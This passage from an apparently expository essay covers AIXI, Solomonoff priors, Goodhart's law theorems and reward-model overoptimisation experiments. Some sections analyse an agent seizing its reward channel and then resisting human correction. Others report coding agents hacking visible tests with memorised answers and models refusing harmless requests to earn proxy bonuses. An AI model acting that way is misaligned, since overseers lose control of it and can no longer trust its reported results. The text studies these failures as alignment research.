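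AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and weights them by a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The theorist first chooses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin ℓ times. Simple environments therefore start out more probable than complicated ones, which is a mathematical version of Occam's razor.

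As percepts arrive, the agent performs Bayesian updating, multiplying the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened. Suppose for illustration that a 10-bit program describes a fair coin and a 20-bit program describes a coin that always lands heads. The fair coin starts 1,024 times as probable, since 2^(−10) is 1,024 times 2^(−20). Each head is twice as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so it provides one bit of evidence for the second. After ten heads in a row the two hypotheses are equally probable, and after twenty the second is 1,024 times as probable as the first.

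The agent needs those ten tosses however fast its computer is. If the longer program instead correctly describes a coin that lands heads three times in four, each toss supplies on average only about 0.19 bits of evidence, and the agent needs about 53 tosses. Unlimited computation might help the agent think of a better experiment, such as turning the coin over to see whether both sides are heads, but the agent would still have to do the experiment to get the data.

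Solomonoff's method uses data sparingly. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that when the method predicts a sequence that some program could generate, its total number of mistakes is at most proportional to the length of the shortest such program. A more complicated world may therefore take more mistakes to learn, and a faster computer does not change the bound.

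To choose an action, AIXI combines these weights with planning. For an agent that cares equally about all rewards up to some final cycle, the rule is

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(p) 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the last sum covers every program p for which U(p, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ.

Here k is the current cycle and m is the last. The action in cycle k is aₖ, and the percept eₖ contains the reward rₖ. U is the universal machine, p is a program that could be the environment, and ℓ(p) is its length in bits. Σ(eₖ) adds up the results for all possible percepts, and max(aₘ) takes the result of the best action. "Argmax" gives the best action instead of its score.

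The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that reproduce both the actual past and one possible future. It excludes programs that don't reproduce the past, which accomplishes the Bayesian updating. The bracket contains the rewards in that possible future. The alternating sums and maxima then work back to the present, averaging over the environment's possible responses and selecting the agent's best action at each step. Shannon's exhaustive chess search has the same structure, except that the rules are given and the search uses the opponent's most damaging reply instead of an average over replies.

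Planning also leads AIXI to explore. Suppose only two hypotheses remain, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The left lever gives a reward of 0.6 under both, while the right lever gives 0 under the first and 1 under the second. With one cycle left, the agent should pull the left lever, because the right one gives only 0.2 on average. With ten cycles left, always pulling the left lever gives a total reward of 6. Trying the right lever once and then sticking to whichever is better gives 10 with probability 0.2 and 5.4 with probability 0.8, an average of 6.32. Trying the right lever first gives a higher expected total whenever more than six cycles remain.

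Yudkowsky (2015) calls AIXI "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory", unrealistic but necessary for understanding more complicated cases. He thinks it could, to a first approximation, solve every ordinary problem that a human being or an intergalactic civilisation could.

### The sense in which AIXI is optimal

Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their mathematical version is

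Υ(π) = Σ(ν) 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν)

where π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and ν is one of the computable environments. V(π, ν) is the reward that the policy can expect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.

AIXI gets the highest possible score because it maximises this same weighted average over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. It is optimal only in this average sense, so another agent can do better in a particular environment. For example, a player built for fair coins guesses one head from the first toss, whereas AIXI may lose a few rounds while it learns.

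This choice of average is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes a measure based on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The measure also ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems like a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person because its brain was smaller. *A General Theory of Intelligence* disputes this argument and objects that AIXI assumes unlimited resources. Ignoring resources is reasonable if the aim is to find an upper bound on intelligence, but it gives little guidance for programming a finite machine.

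No program can compute AIXI's choices, for reasons connected with the halting problem. Hutter therefore designed a bounded variant, AIXItl, that considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. AIXItl keeps only the programs it can prove never overestimate their reward, and follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter shows that AIXItl is more intelligent, in his formal sense, than any other agent with the same limits t and l.

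AIXItl needs on the order of t × 2^l time in each cycle, because it runs about 2^l programs. If l is 100 bits, roughly the length of a twelve-letter word, and t is a millionth of a second, each decision takes about 40 million billion years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more bits in the same time. AIXItl outdoes every agent that takes time t, but it takes vastly longer than t itself. It is therefore much like Russell's slow chess program.

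### Why a reward maximiser might seize its reward

AIXI's goal is to receive high numbers through a reward channel. Legg and Hutter chose this arrangement because it works even for an agent that doesn't understand language, and they compare it to training an animal with treats. The animal may want only the treats, but as long as the trainer controls the supply, the trainer can use them to teach it many tricks.

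Suppose an agent earns 0.7 per cycle from honest work. It could instead take control of the channel, earning nothing for 20 cycles and then 1 per cycle. Over m cycles, honest work earns 0.7m and the takeover earns m − 20, so the takeover is better if the agent looks at least 67 cycles ahead. Afterwards the agent would have reason to stop people from regaining control, because losing it would reduce its later rewards.

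If the takeover had only a one in ten chance of success, and people would cut off all rewards after a failure, honest work would always be better. An agent could therefore work reliably for years because it was too weak to gain from a takeover. Greater ability would change its best plan without changing its goal. The Omni Test looks for this kind of fault. Yudkowsky treats AIXI as a central example of an agent that seizes its reward signal.

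This calculation applies equally to a machine with modest computing power. It requires an agent that pursues the signal, plans far enough ahead and has a realistic chance of success. AIXI pursues the signal by definition, so the model is not evidence that a system trained with rewards would do the same.

In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, Menezes (2016), by contrast, expects a designed superintelligence to eventually stop acting. He considers a program that solves a sliding-block puzzle and scores 100 minus the number of moves. The shortest solution takes two moves and scores 98. If the program can rewrite its scoring rule to give infinity in every position, it has nothing left to gain and becomes inert. Menezes draws the odd conclusion that protecting the rule better makes a designed superintelligence more dangerous, because it stays active for longer.

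His argument assumes that the program compares plans by the score it will report after the change. A program that judged plans by its present rule would have no reason to rewrite the rule, because doing so would leave the puzzle unsolved. AIXI cannot rewrite its goal, its rewards cannot exceed a fixed maximum, and it counts the rewards from every future cycle up to the last. Even if it controlled the reward channel, it would still prefer a 99.99 per cent chance of keeping control to a 99.9 per cent chance.

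### A world without AIXI in it

AIXI considers only worlds that a program can simulate. No program can simulate AIXI, so none of the worlds it considers contains AIXI. It can learn that rewards stop after certain actions, but it cannot consider the hypothesis that its own reasoning runs on hardware that a falling anvil could destroy. Two AIXIs that meet cannot represent each other correctly either. The model leaves out part of what makes an AI's situation dangerous, including people's ability to inspect, alter or copy it.

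### The choice of prior

AIXI's weights depend on which universal machine the theorist chooses, because a program that is short on one may be long on another. For pure prediction the choice matters little, since a different machine changes the bound on the number of mistakes only by a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI, whose actions determine what it observes, has no similar guarantee.

One example is the "dogmatic prior", which can be built around any computable policy, such as doing nothing. It assigns a high initial weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy. In that world, if the agent ever departs from the policy, it receives zero reward forever. While the agent follows the policy, this world and a normal one produce exactly the same percepts, so no evidence can distinguish them. The agent therefore has as much reason to expect the punishment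 as it did at the start.

With the parameter ε set to 0.01, the agent expects a reward of less than 0.01 from any departure from its current policy. If it expects a reward of 0.02 from doing nothing, it will keep doing nothing even when another action would actually earn a reward of 1. Unlimited computation does not help, because the agent can discover its mistake only by trying another action, which it expects to earn less. In a game of predicting random-looking bits, a dogmatic AIXI could get a third of them right, while tossing a coin would get half right.

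The Legg-Hutter measure has the same problem because it uses the same kind of weights. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, Leike and Hutter can find weights that make it almost the most intelligent policy possible. They conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory, dependent on the choice of the UTM" (universal Turing machine). *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

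Nobody would choose such a prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. One attempt was to find machines that other machines can easily imitate, but the calculation had no stable answer. Requiring short translations between machines doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the starting machine. An alternative is to make the agent explore more. One such agent eventually learns to do well with any prior, but only by taking actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the formal standard by walking into a trap, because once it is trapped, even the best possible policy earns very little reward.

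### The malign prior

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in a blog post that Solomonoff's prior might be "malign", meaning that something inside it might manipulate whoever used it. Mark Xu later set out the case in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The prior includes every program, and some short programs simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, for example, can produce rich patterns from simple rules. Intelligent beings with goals of their own might evolve in some of these universes.

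Such beings might work out that somebody elsewhere was using their universe as a hypothesis. They could then make part of it reproduce that person's observations accurately, and change the output just before an important decision. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* tells a story from the beings' side. An extremely long-lived civilisation finds that its laws of physics are suspiciously simple, perhaps generated by a Turing machine with only 22 states, and begins to suspect that its universe is one of these hypotheses.

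The manipulation matters only if these programs carry enough weight. Suppose, for illustration, that the true description of a user's world takes 500 bits, including the bits needed to locate the user's data in that world. If a 490-bit program containing a universe of manipulators could produce the same data, it would start 1,024 times as probable. Observations would not reduce that advantage until the deception began, because the program would reproduce the data faithfully until then. Nobody knows which description would actually be shorter.

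A sceptic writes in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* that the argument never made sense to them, while Charlie Steiner accepted the conclusion under the title "It's not a big deal". One difficulty is that the simulated beings are products of ordinary programs, so they cannot calculate the exact prior they want to influence. They would have to approximate it, and their approximation might have to contain still cruder ones. It is unclear whether they could predict the user's behaviour well enough to manipulate it.

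The argument cannot be tested directly because nobody can run Solomonoff's prior. It also depends heavily on the absence of limits. A predictor too small to simulate a universe full of intelligent beings could not be misled by them in this way. In Norton's terms, the limit system may have a fault that many of the systems leading up to it lack.

### Agents that belong to their own worlds

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) addresses AIXI's inability to represent itself. The paper's agent forms hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent. It therefore predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and has to learn about itself as it learns about everything else.

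The agent's predictions become accurate only if the true universe is among its hypotheses, a condition called a "grain of truth". This condition is hard to satisfy when several such agents predict one another, because each agent's behaviour depends on what the others expect. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy it with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can consult the same device. Their agents can then predict one another consistently, however many layers of "I think that you think" are involved.

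This change to the model also changes what the agent does. The same code can describe two similar agents, so a universe that contains them has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. The embedded agent therefore expects similar agents to behave alike, and treats its own choice as evidence about theirs.

Suppose an agent with unlimited computation plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against another agent. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that considers only what its choice causes will defect, even against an exact copy of itself. An embedded agent expects a copy to match its choice, so it compares 3 points with 1 and cooperates. If the other agent matches its choice with probability c, cooperating gives an average of 3c points and defecting gives 5 − 4c, so the embedded agent cooperates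 when c is above about 71 per cent.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence in this way. Either way, defection now looks much less like a general consequence of unlimited intelligence. Neyman's players could cooperate because their memory was limited, but these agents cooperate without that limit because they count themselves as part of the world. The new model is no easier to build than AIXI. It also still gives more weight to universes with short programs, so somebody has to choose the machine used to measure program length.

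### An endpoint with six kinds of limit

Legg and Hutter co-wrote a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). *From AGI to ASI* treats AIXI as the endpoint of a continuous scale of intelligence, an endpoint that real systems can approach only from below. It places artificial superintelligence (ASI) well short of AIXI. An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on one problem with the technology of 2010, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

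Brute-force approximation of AIXI gains little from more computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better hardware, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, AIXItl could consider programs only about 3.3 bits longer each year. They see more promise in training large models to predict huge amounts of data, and regard this as a limited form of universal prediction that improves with scale. But they call the case for reaching superintelligence this way neither complete nor conclusive, and compare their theory to thermodynamics, which does not specify how to build an engine.

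They also list six kinds of limit on any superintelligence. A frictionless AI would escape only some of them.

| Kind of limit | Example | For a frictionless AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Light has a finite speed, and erasing information takes energy | Assumed away where it restricts speed, memory or communication |
| Real time | Weather, organisms and economies change at their own pace | Remains where simulation is not accurate enough |
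| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible, and building takes time and energy | Only the time disappears |
| Ignorance | Knowledge is incomplete and measurements are imprecise | Remains |
| Complexity theory | Some solvable problems may take impractically long | Disappears |
| Logic | No program can determine whether every program will finish | Remains for ordinary programs, however fast |

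AIXI's need for ten bits of evidence is a limit due to ignorance, and its incomputability is a limit due to logic. This list of limits is much less useful for forecasting particular achievements. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is not easy to tell from any of these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a human brain or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state.

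## Theorems and experiments on maximising an imperfect goal

An agent like AIXI may seize the channel through which its rewards arrive. Even an AI that leaves the channel alone can do harm if its rewards measure something slightly different from what its makers want. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, exam results are a fair guide to what pupils know until teachers start to teach only what the exam covers.

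Greater efficiency could make the problem worse because an option can score well on a proxy either by being good or through an error in the proxy. A weak search compares a few ordinary options, which the proxy probably ranks sensibly. A stronger search also finds strange options, some of which may score well only because of such errors. An instrumentally efficient AI would find every overrated option that people could identify, so its makers could not rely on it to overlook a loophole.

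*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that maximising an incomplete proxy does not necessarily cause harm, because a single number can rank every option correctly for a particular task. For harm to occur, the proxy must contain an error that matters, and the search must be able to exploit it. Theorists have therefore tried to identify which errors become harmful as the search gets stronger.

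### Goals that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who can change the world only through a robot. The world has L attributes, and the person wants more of every one. The robot's goal depends on only J of them, where J < L. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible. C increases with every attribute, so the attributes compete for shared resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot may use any method that eventually maximises its goal within the constraint.

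Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. People value the sum of four attributes, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100. The designers include only the first two attributes in the system's goal. Suppose, for illustration, that the attributes start at 2, 4, 4 and 8, for a total of 18, and that none can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources towards the first two, it may pass through a state in which all four are 5 and the total is 20. But its goal is highest when the first two are about 7.1 and the others are zero, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that people eventually end up worse off than at the start whichever two attributes the designers choose.

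A slow system would give people a chance to stop it at 20. A frictionless AI would go straight to 14.1.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's goal is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise something in its goal, so the state would not be final.

This may do little harm if the floors are high. The main theorem is that people can end up below any level of utility, however low, if the floor on an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds in general only if, for any given level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad.

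An example with two attributes shows how this works. Suppose that people value a + b, the constraint is e^a + e^b ≤ 2, and the world starts at a = b = 0. The robot maximises a alone. It can never raise a above ln 2, or about 0.69, however far it lowers b. Lowering b from −5 to −10 raises a by only 0.003 and reduces a + b by about 5. A robot that ignored such small gains would stop early, but one that takes every gain will keep lowering b to its minimum. If that minimum is −100, a + b ends at about −99.3.

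The result depends heavily on b being missing from the robot's goal altogether. If the goal were a + 0.1b, which gives b a tenth of its proper weight, the robot would stop at a = 0.60 and b = −1.70. People would lose about 1.1, even if b had no lower limit. Giving something a badly wrong weight can therefore be much safer than omitting it, and the theorem covers only omissions.

Small errors in a proxy's weights can still be serious when an agent acts over a long time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a proxy that gives a little credit for reaching a stepping stone to the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points, and the agent then needs about 1,000 steps to get back into position. It averages about 0.1 points per step. If the proxy also gives 5 points, a twentieth of the main reward, for each step spent on the stepping stone, the agent's best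 plan becomes standing there forever, although people get nothing from it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes the limiting case, in which the robot keeps improving its score. If the score approaches its upper limit, utility falls below any given level after some finite time. It does not specify when this happens, and a weak robot might never reach that point in practice. The theorem also assumes that the person never intervenes and that everything left out of the goal competes with what is in it.

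In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion by counting how much information a goal contains about what people want. Their agent knows exactly how the world responds to its actions and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. They argue that, under their conditions, designers would have to supply impractically many bits to make a fixed goal about outcomes safe.

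Marklund and colleagues count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The first is an untrained robot that knows nothing about the world and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal, which may rearrange the world until it suits nobody. The harm comes from the second robot's competence, and they show that limiting an agent's ability by the right amount can both prevent catastrophe and produce valuable results. They consider worlds where nearly all possible outcomes are worth much less to people than the present one. If good outcomes were common, a wrong goal would be less dangerous.

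### Choosing the best of n options

A simpler model shows what happens as a search grows. An AI looks at n options and picks the one with the highest proxy score, which is the option's true value plus an error. Suppose first that value and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The best of 100 options then has an expected score of about 3.5, and the best of a million about 6.9. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of such a score is real:

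expected true value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

This version applies when both averages are 0. Here the variances are equal, so on average half the score is true value. The expected true value is about 1.8 for n = 100 and 3.4 for n = 1,000,000. As n grows, the AI's choices fall further short of their scores, but their expected true value keeps rising. It rises slowly because the expected maximum of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln n). With a trillion options, it would still be only about 5.0.

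With a noisier proxy, searching more options still raises the expected true value, but by less. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of the chosen option's score is true value on average, and the expected true value rises from 0.8 for 100 options to 1.5 for a million.

The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose one option in 10,000 contains a loophole that adds at least 100 points to its score and is unrelated to its true value. The size of the bonus follows a power law, in which the chance that it exceeds 100 × k points is 1/k².

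| Options searched | True value with normal errors only | True value with rare loopholes as well |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | about 0 |

A search of 100 options will probably find no loophole, but a search of a million will find about 100. The one with the largest bonus will then win almost regardless of its value, so the AI's choice will be, on average, about as good as an option picked at random.

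*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. If error and value are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of options above a score threshold returns to the average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies true values within fixed bounds and adds an intermediate case. With a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially, the expected value rises to a plateau.

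*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which too much optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The loopholes in the table produce only the weak form, with a return to the average rather than a disaster, because bad options are no more likely than good ones to have them.

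### When the worst options have the largest errors

The strong form can appear even with normal errors if they vary more for bad options than for good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct and wrong answers whose scores follow two different normal distributions. Correct answers have the higher average score, but wrong answers have the wider spread. A larger search helps at first and then starts to favour wrong answers at roughly

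n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong.

Suppose that correct answers have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have an average of 0. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, the search starts to favour wrong answers at about 7 options. At 1.25, this happens at about 3,000 options, and at 1.1, at about 5 × 10^21. An unlimited search would favour wrong answers in all three cases, but in the last one nobody will ever compare enough options for the fault to matter.

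Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is right on average at every level of true value. Options with true values between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. At very high proxy scores, the expected true value falls to zero, because mediocre options with large errors are far more common than excellent ones. If the options with large errors were dangerous, a search for the highest score would pick dangerous options.

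Gui and colleagues prove that a search of this kind can do worse than random selection. In one of their simulations where a larger search made results worse, the proxy still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so ranking ordinary options well gives little protection. The effect of the tails can also reverse when independence is not assumed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which the true goal falls towards zero, faster when the errors have lighter tails.

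These results mean that unlimited computation alone does not determine whether an AI's wrong goal is disastrous. An unlimited search could find the best option, an average one or the worst, depending on the form of the errors. Testing a finite search cannot rule out a decline in a larger one. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, one heavy-tailed error produced no decline up to 512 options, although in theory a decline must eventually occur.

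### Experiments with reward models

Chatbot developers often use a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They can have a chatbot write several answers and keep the one with the highest predicted reward, or use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write such answers. Both methods maximise a proxy for what people prefer, so researchers can use them to measure whether maximising the proxy leads to answers people like less.

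Asking people about every answer would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then searched for answers that scored highly on a small model and scored those answers with the gold model.

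The gold score first rose and then fell, which they call overoptimisation. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the choice of answers has moved from the chatbot's original habits. For the best of n answers it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, these curves fitted the gold score:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

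The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. This was a real test, but it covered a small range of d, which rose only from about 2.4 to 3.2 when sixty times as many answers were searched.

The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting score at twice that distance. If it peaked at n = 1,000, for example, the answer selected from about 50 billion would be no better than the chatbot's first attempt. Beyond that point, the formula predicts that losses keep growing. Nobody has tested it on searches of that size, and Gao and colleagues advise caution about extrapolating it.

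Independent normal errors cannot explain the decline, because with such errors more search always helps. Gao and colleagues suspect that the search reached answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. A reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then give high scores to answers that are far too long. Using reward models with more parameters or more training data reduced overoptimisation. A chatbot five times as large gave better answers to begin with but showed about the same amount of overoptimisation, so in this experiment greater ability did not make an imperfect goal more dangerous.

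*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits training methods that use no separate reward model.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores for random strings could have been heavy-tailed or light-tailed. Finally, they used an algorithm to search for texts with extreme rewards, and found no rewards large enough to cause the collapse in their theory.

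This is mildly reassuring about those two models. However, the researchers could search only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible texts, and light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. They also think errors and true value are probably related in practice, which would explain why Gao and colleagues saw a decline without heavy tails.

They also test a common safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence that discourages a chatbot from straying far from its original behaviour. If answers with enormous rewards are not too rare, a chatbot can greatly increase its average reward by giving them slightly more often. The KL divergence stays small, and the chatbot's answers are no better on average. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that choosing the best of n answers avoids this severe form of the problem for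 rewards with moderately heavy tails.

### Results from 2026

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and compared up to 8,192 answers per question. As the number of labelled comparisons, M, increased from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score the search reached grew roughly as √(ln M).

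They also prove that in a simplified model, where the true rewards of answers are independent and normally distributed, no amount of search can raise the expected reward by more than σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a question. With p = 1, this limit rises from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ as M goes from 600 to 300,000. The same limit would apply to a frictionless AI that learned about people's wishes only from these comparisons, although a real AI may have other sources, such as everything people have written about what they like.

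Gui and colleagues looked for declines in existing sets of answers from five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. Failures among the highest-scoring answers were rare and occurred only in coding tasks. In a separate experiment, they generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. No reward model showed a clear decline when it was given the question. When one of them was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256. These searches were small, so the results provide little evidence about what a much stronger one would find.

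Larger tasks leave more room for loopholes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, 2026) gave AI coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data-format reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked features one at a time, while hidden tests checked whether those features worked together. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. The paper uses the difference between the two pass rates as a measure of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy without doing what people wanted.

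Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The gap reached 100 points on some of the largest tasks. More search did not reliably close it and sometimes widened it. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs. That is plainly cheating, but some of the gap probably comes from programs that fail the hidden tests because the agent tried to make their features work together and could not.

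The more capable models had smaller gaps. By contrast, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that in one training environment, reward hacking appeared only in models above a certain size. A more capable model may be better at both understanding the task and finding loopholes, and which effect is larger seems to depend on the task and the training. Training can also make hacking worse in a model of fixed size. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), proxy rewards rose while the answers did steadily worse on an independent check. Some models learned to refuse harmless requests, and others mentioned objects in a picture only because doing so earned a bonus.

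### Softer search and uncertain goals

One reply to these results is that an AI need not search for the best score. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* recommends stopping training early and limiting how strongly a proxy influences the choice among answers. An AI could also pick at random from the top 1 per cent of options, a design called a quantilizer.

In the loophole example, about one option in 100 within the top 1 per cent has a loophole, however many options the AI looks at. The expected true value of its choice is therefore about 1.9 for any large n, while the value for the AI that takes the top score falls to zero. Unlimited computation does no harm here because the AI does not use it to narrow its choice further. However, the AI gives up the 3.4 it could have had if all the errors were normal. It also still chooses a loophole about once in every 100 decisions,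 which is too often if a single loophole is fatal.

A developer must also choose a limit on n. Gui and colleagues can recommend one for a particular reward model, but only after checking some of the answers it selects against correct ones. For a task that nobody can check, the developer would have to guess the limit.

Another reply is to make the AI uncertain about its goal. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes two such methods. In inverse reward design, the AI treats the stated goal as evidence of what its designers wanted in the situations they had in mind. In an assistance game, the AI's success depends on a person's true goal, which it has to learn.

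The selection example shows why this could help. An AI that knew about the loopholes would recognise a score above 100 as a sign of error. It could discard those options and choose the best of the rest, so a million options would again give a true value of about 3.4. More computation would then help. But the AI needs a good description of how the proxy goes wrong, and if that description leaves out a kind of error, a stronger search may find options with that error.

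Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a robot which wastes no resources can keep making things better if people repeatedly update its goal to cover what currently matters most to them. The robot must change the world slowly enough for people to react, so this fails for a frictionless AI, which would finish before anyone could send the first correction. Repeated updates may work for a powerful AI that acts at a limited speed and does not resist correction. A robot that held every omitted attribute constant would be safe however fast it acted, but it would need to know what those attributes were.

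### Systems that do not maximise

Some critics object that the theorems are about maximisers, while today's AI systems learn habits from data and may be only what Grace calls "pseudo-agents". Training a system to imitate people also gives it no goal in the outside world. Marklund and colleagues accept this distinction and warn only about goals that reward outcomes.

If the critics are right about a particular system, imagining it with more computation does not make the theorems apply to it. A chatbot that imitates its training data does not become a maximiser when its computer gets faster. A chatbot that writes a single answer also does not keep searching, as the outcome pump does.

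However, a process outside the system can do the maximising. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the chatbot that wrote the answers did not need to aim for a high score, because the researchers' program picked the highest-scoring answer. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, including bad behaviour. Neither method finds the highest possible score, but both can move far enough towards it for the gold score to fall.

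Developers also have a reason to keep using goals that reward outcomes. Marklund and colleagues give the example of curing cancer, which an AI cannot learn to do by imitating people because nobody knows how. Designers could instead reward the AI for succeeding.

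## Proofs about what unlimited computation cannot do

Some of the results about maximising an imperfect goal concern a search with no limit, and such a search may not make sense. Bostrom's suspicion that Finney's infinitely fast computer was self-contradictory rests on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no ordinary program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever finish. The proof holds however fast the program doing the checking runs.

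### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually finishes. It is easy to tell whether a program halts if all it does is print a word and stop, or keep adding 1 to a number forever. It is much harder if the program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. That program halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to settle it since 1742.

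Suppose someone has written a program called Checker, which takes the text of any program, together with an input, and always reports correctly whether the program would halt on that input. Someone else then uses Checker to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program and runs Checker to find out whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if Checker reports that the program would halt, and halts immediately if Checker reports that it would run forever.

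The colleague then gives Contrary its own text. If Checker reports that Contrary will halt, Contrary loops forever, and if Checker reports that Contrary will run forever, Contrary halts. Checker is wrong either way, so no program can do what Checker was supposed to do, however fast the computer running it.

Ord and Kieu, in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, point out that this contradiction arises only if machines of some type can decide halting for machines of their own type. A hypercomputer, an imagined machine that computes what no ordinary computer could, might decide halting for every ordinary program. Contrary would not create a contradiction in that case, because it is an ordinary program and cannot contain a hypercomputer.

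### Infinitely many steps in two seconds

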